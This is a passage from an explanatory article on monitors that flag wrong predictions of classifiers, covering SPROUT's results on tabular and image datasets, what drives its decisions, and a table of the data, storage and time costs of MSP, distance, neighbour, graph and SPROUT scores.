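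Khokhar and colleagues trained that second model to detect mistakes on tabular data, using more than 13 million predictions from nine classifiers on 26 datasets. They then applied it to five other datasets. A developer with a new dataset can reuse the trained model but still has to set up the measures on the new data.

The best result was for a logistic regression on SDN20, a dataset of network attacks. The classifier was wrong on 22.63% of cases, and SPROUT rejected 22.64%, including every error and almost no correct predictions. For the image network AlexNet on photographs of food, the share of all predictions that were both wrong and accepted fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. SPROUT helped little with flowers and facial expressions.

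In the tabular version, measures that compare the prediction with those of other models accounted for about 87% of the second model's total feature importance. MSP and entropy accounted for 6%, and agreement among neighbours for 0.4%. One of the comparison models is XGBoost, a strong method for tabular data. If XGBoost is nearly always right on SDN20, using its answers directly would avoid most of the errors without rejecting a fifth of the cases.

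Khokhar and colleagues compare SPROUT with classifiers that have no monitor, so their results do not show how much it adds to a threshold on MSP. SPROUT has no certified error rate, but a developer could get one by counting the errors it accepts on fresh labelled data. Because SPROUT's yes-or-no decision is a single fixed rule, this calculation needs no correction for multiple candidate rules.

### What each family costs to run

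The table leaves out the calibration labels that any certified threshold needs.

| Score | Data needed to build it | What the system stores | Extra work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, margin or entropy | None | Nothing | A few operations on the probabilities |
| Distance to a class average | Labelled reference examples, 1,000 in ShiftGuard | One vector per class, about 20 kilobytes for ShiftGuard | One distance |
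| Trust Score and other neighbour checks | Labelled training examples | All reference vectors, about 100 megabytes for CIFAR-10 | A nearest-neighbour search |
| NeighborAgg | Training examples and separate validation labels, 10,000 for CIFAR-10 | The reference vectors and a small learned model | A search within every class and a small calculation |
| Energy spread along existing links | No extra labels | The graph and its nodes' features or scores | Averaging over linked nodes |
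| SPROUT | Training examples, plus past errors for the second model | Several additional models | Total time of about four to five times the classifier's own |

In ShiftGuard, classifying an image took 0.268 milliseconds. Computing a combined score, which includes the distance to a class average, took another 0.008 milliseconds, or about 3% more. Neighbour searches can add much more time, especially without a graphics card. Graph methods such as GEBM can be fast when the links already exist, but a new or corrected link can change the scores of many nodes, so a system whose data keep changing has to recompute them.

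When labels are scarce, they may limit a safeguard more than memory or computation does. Before calibration, ShiftGuard's three-signal score used the labels of 2,000 images and MSP used none, yet MSP accepted more of the test images.
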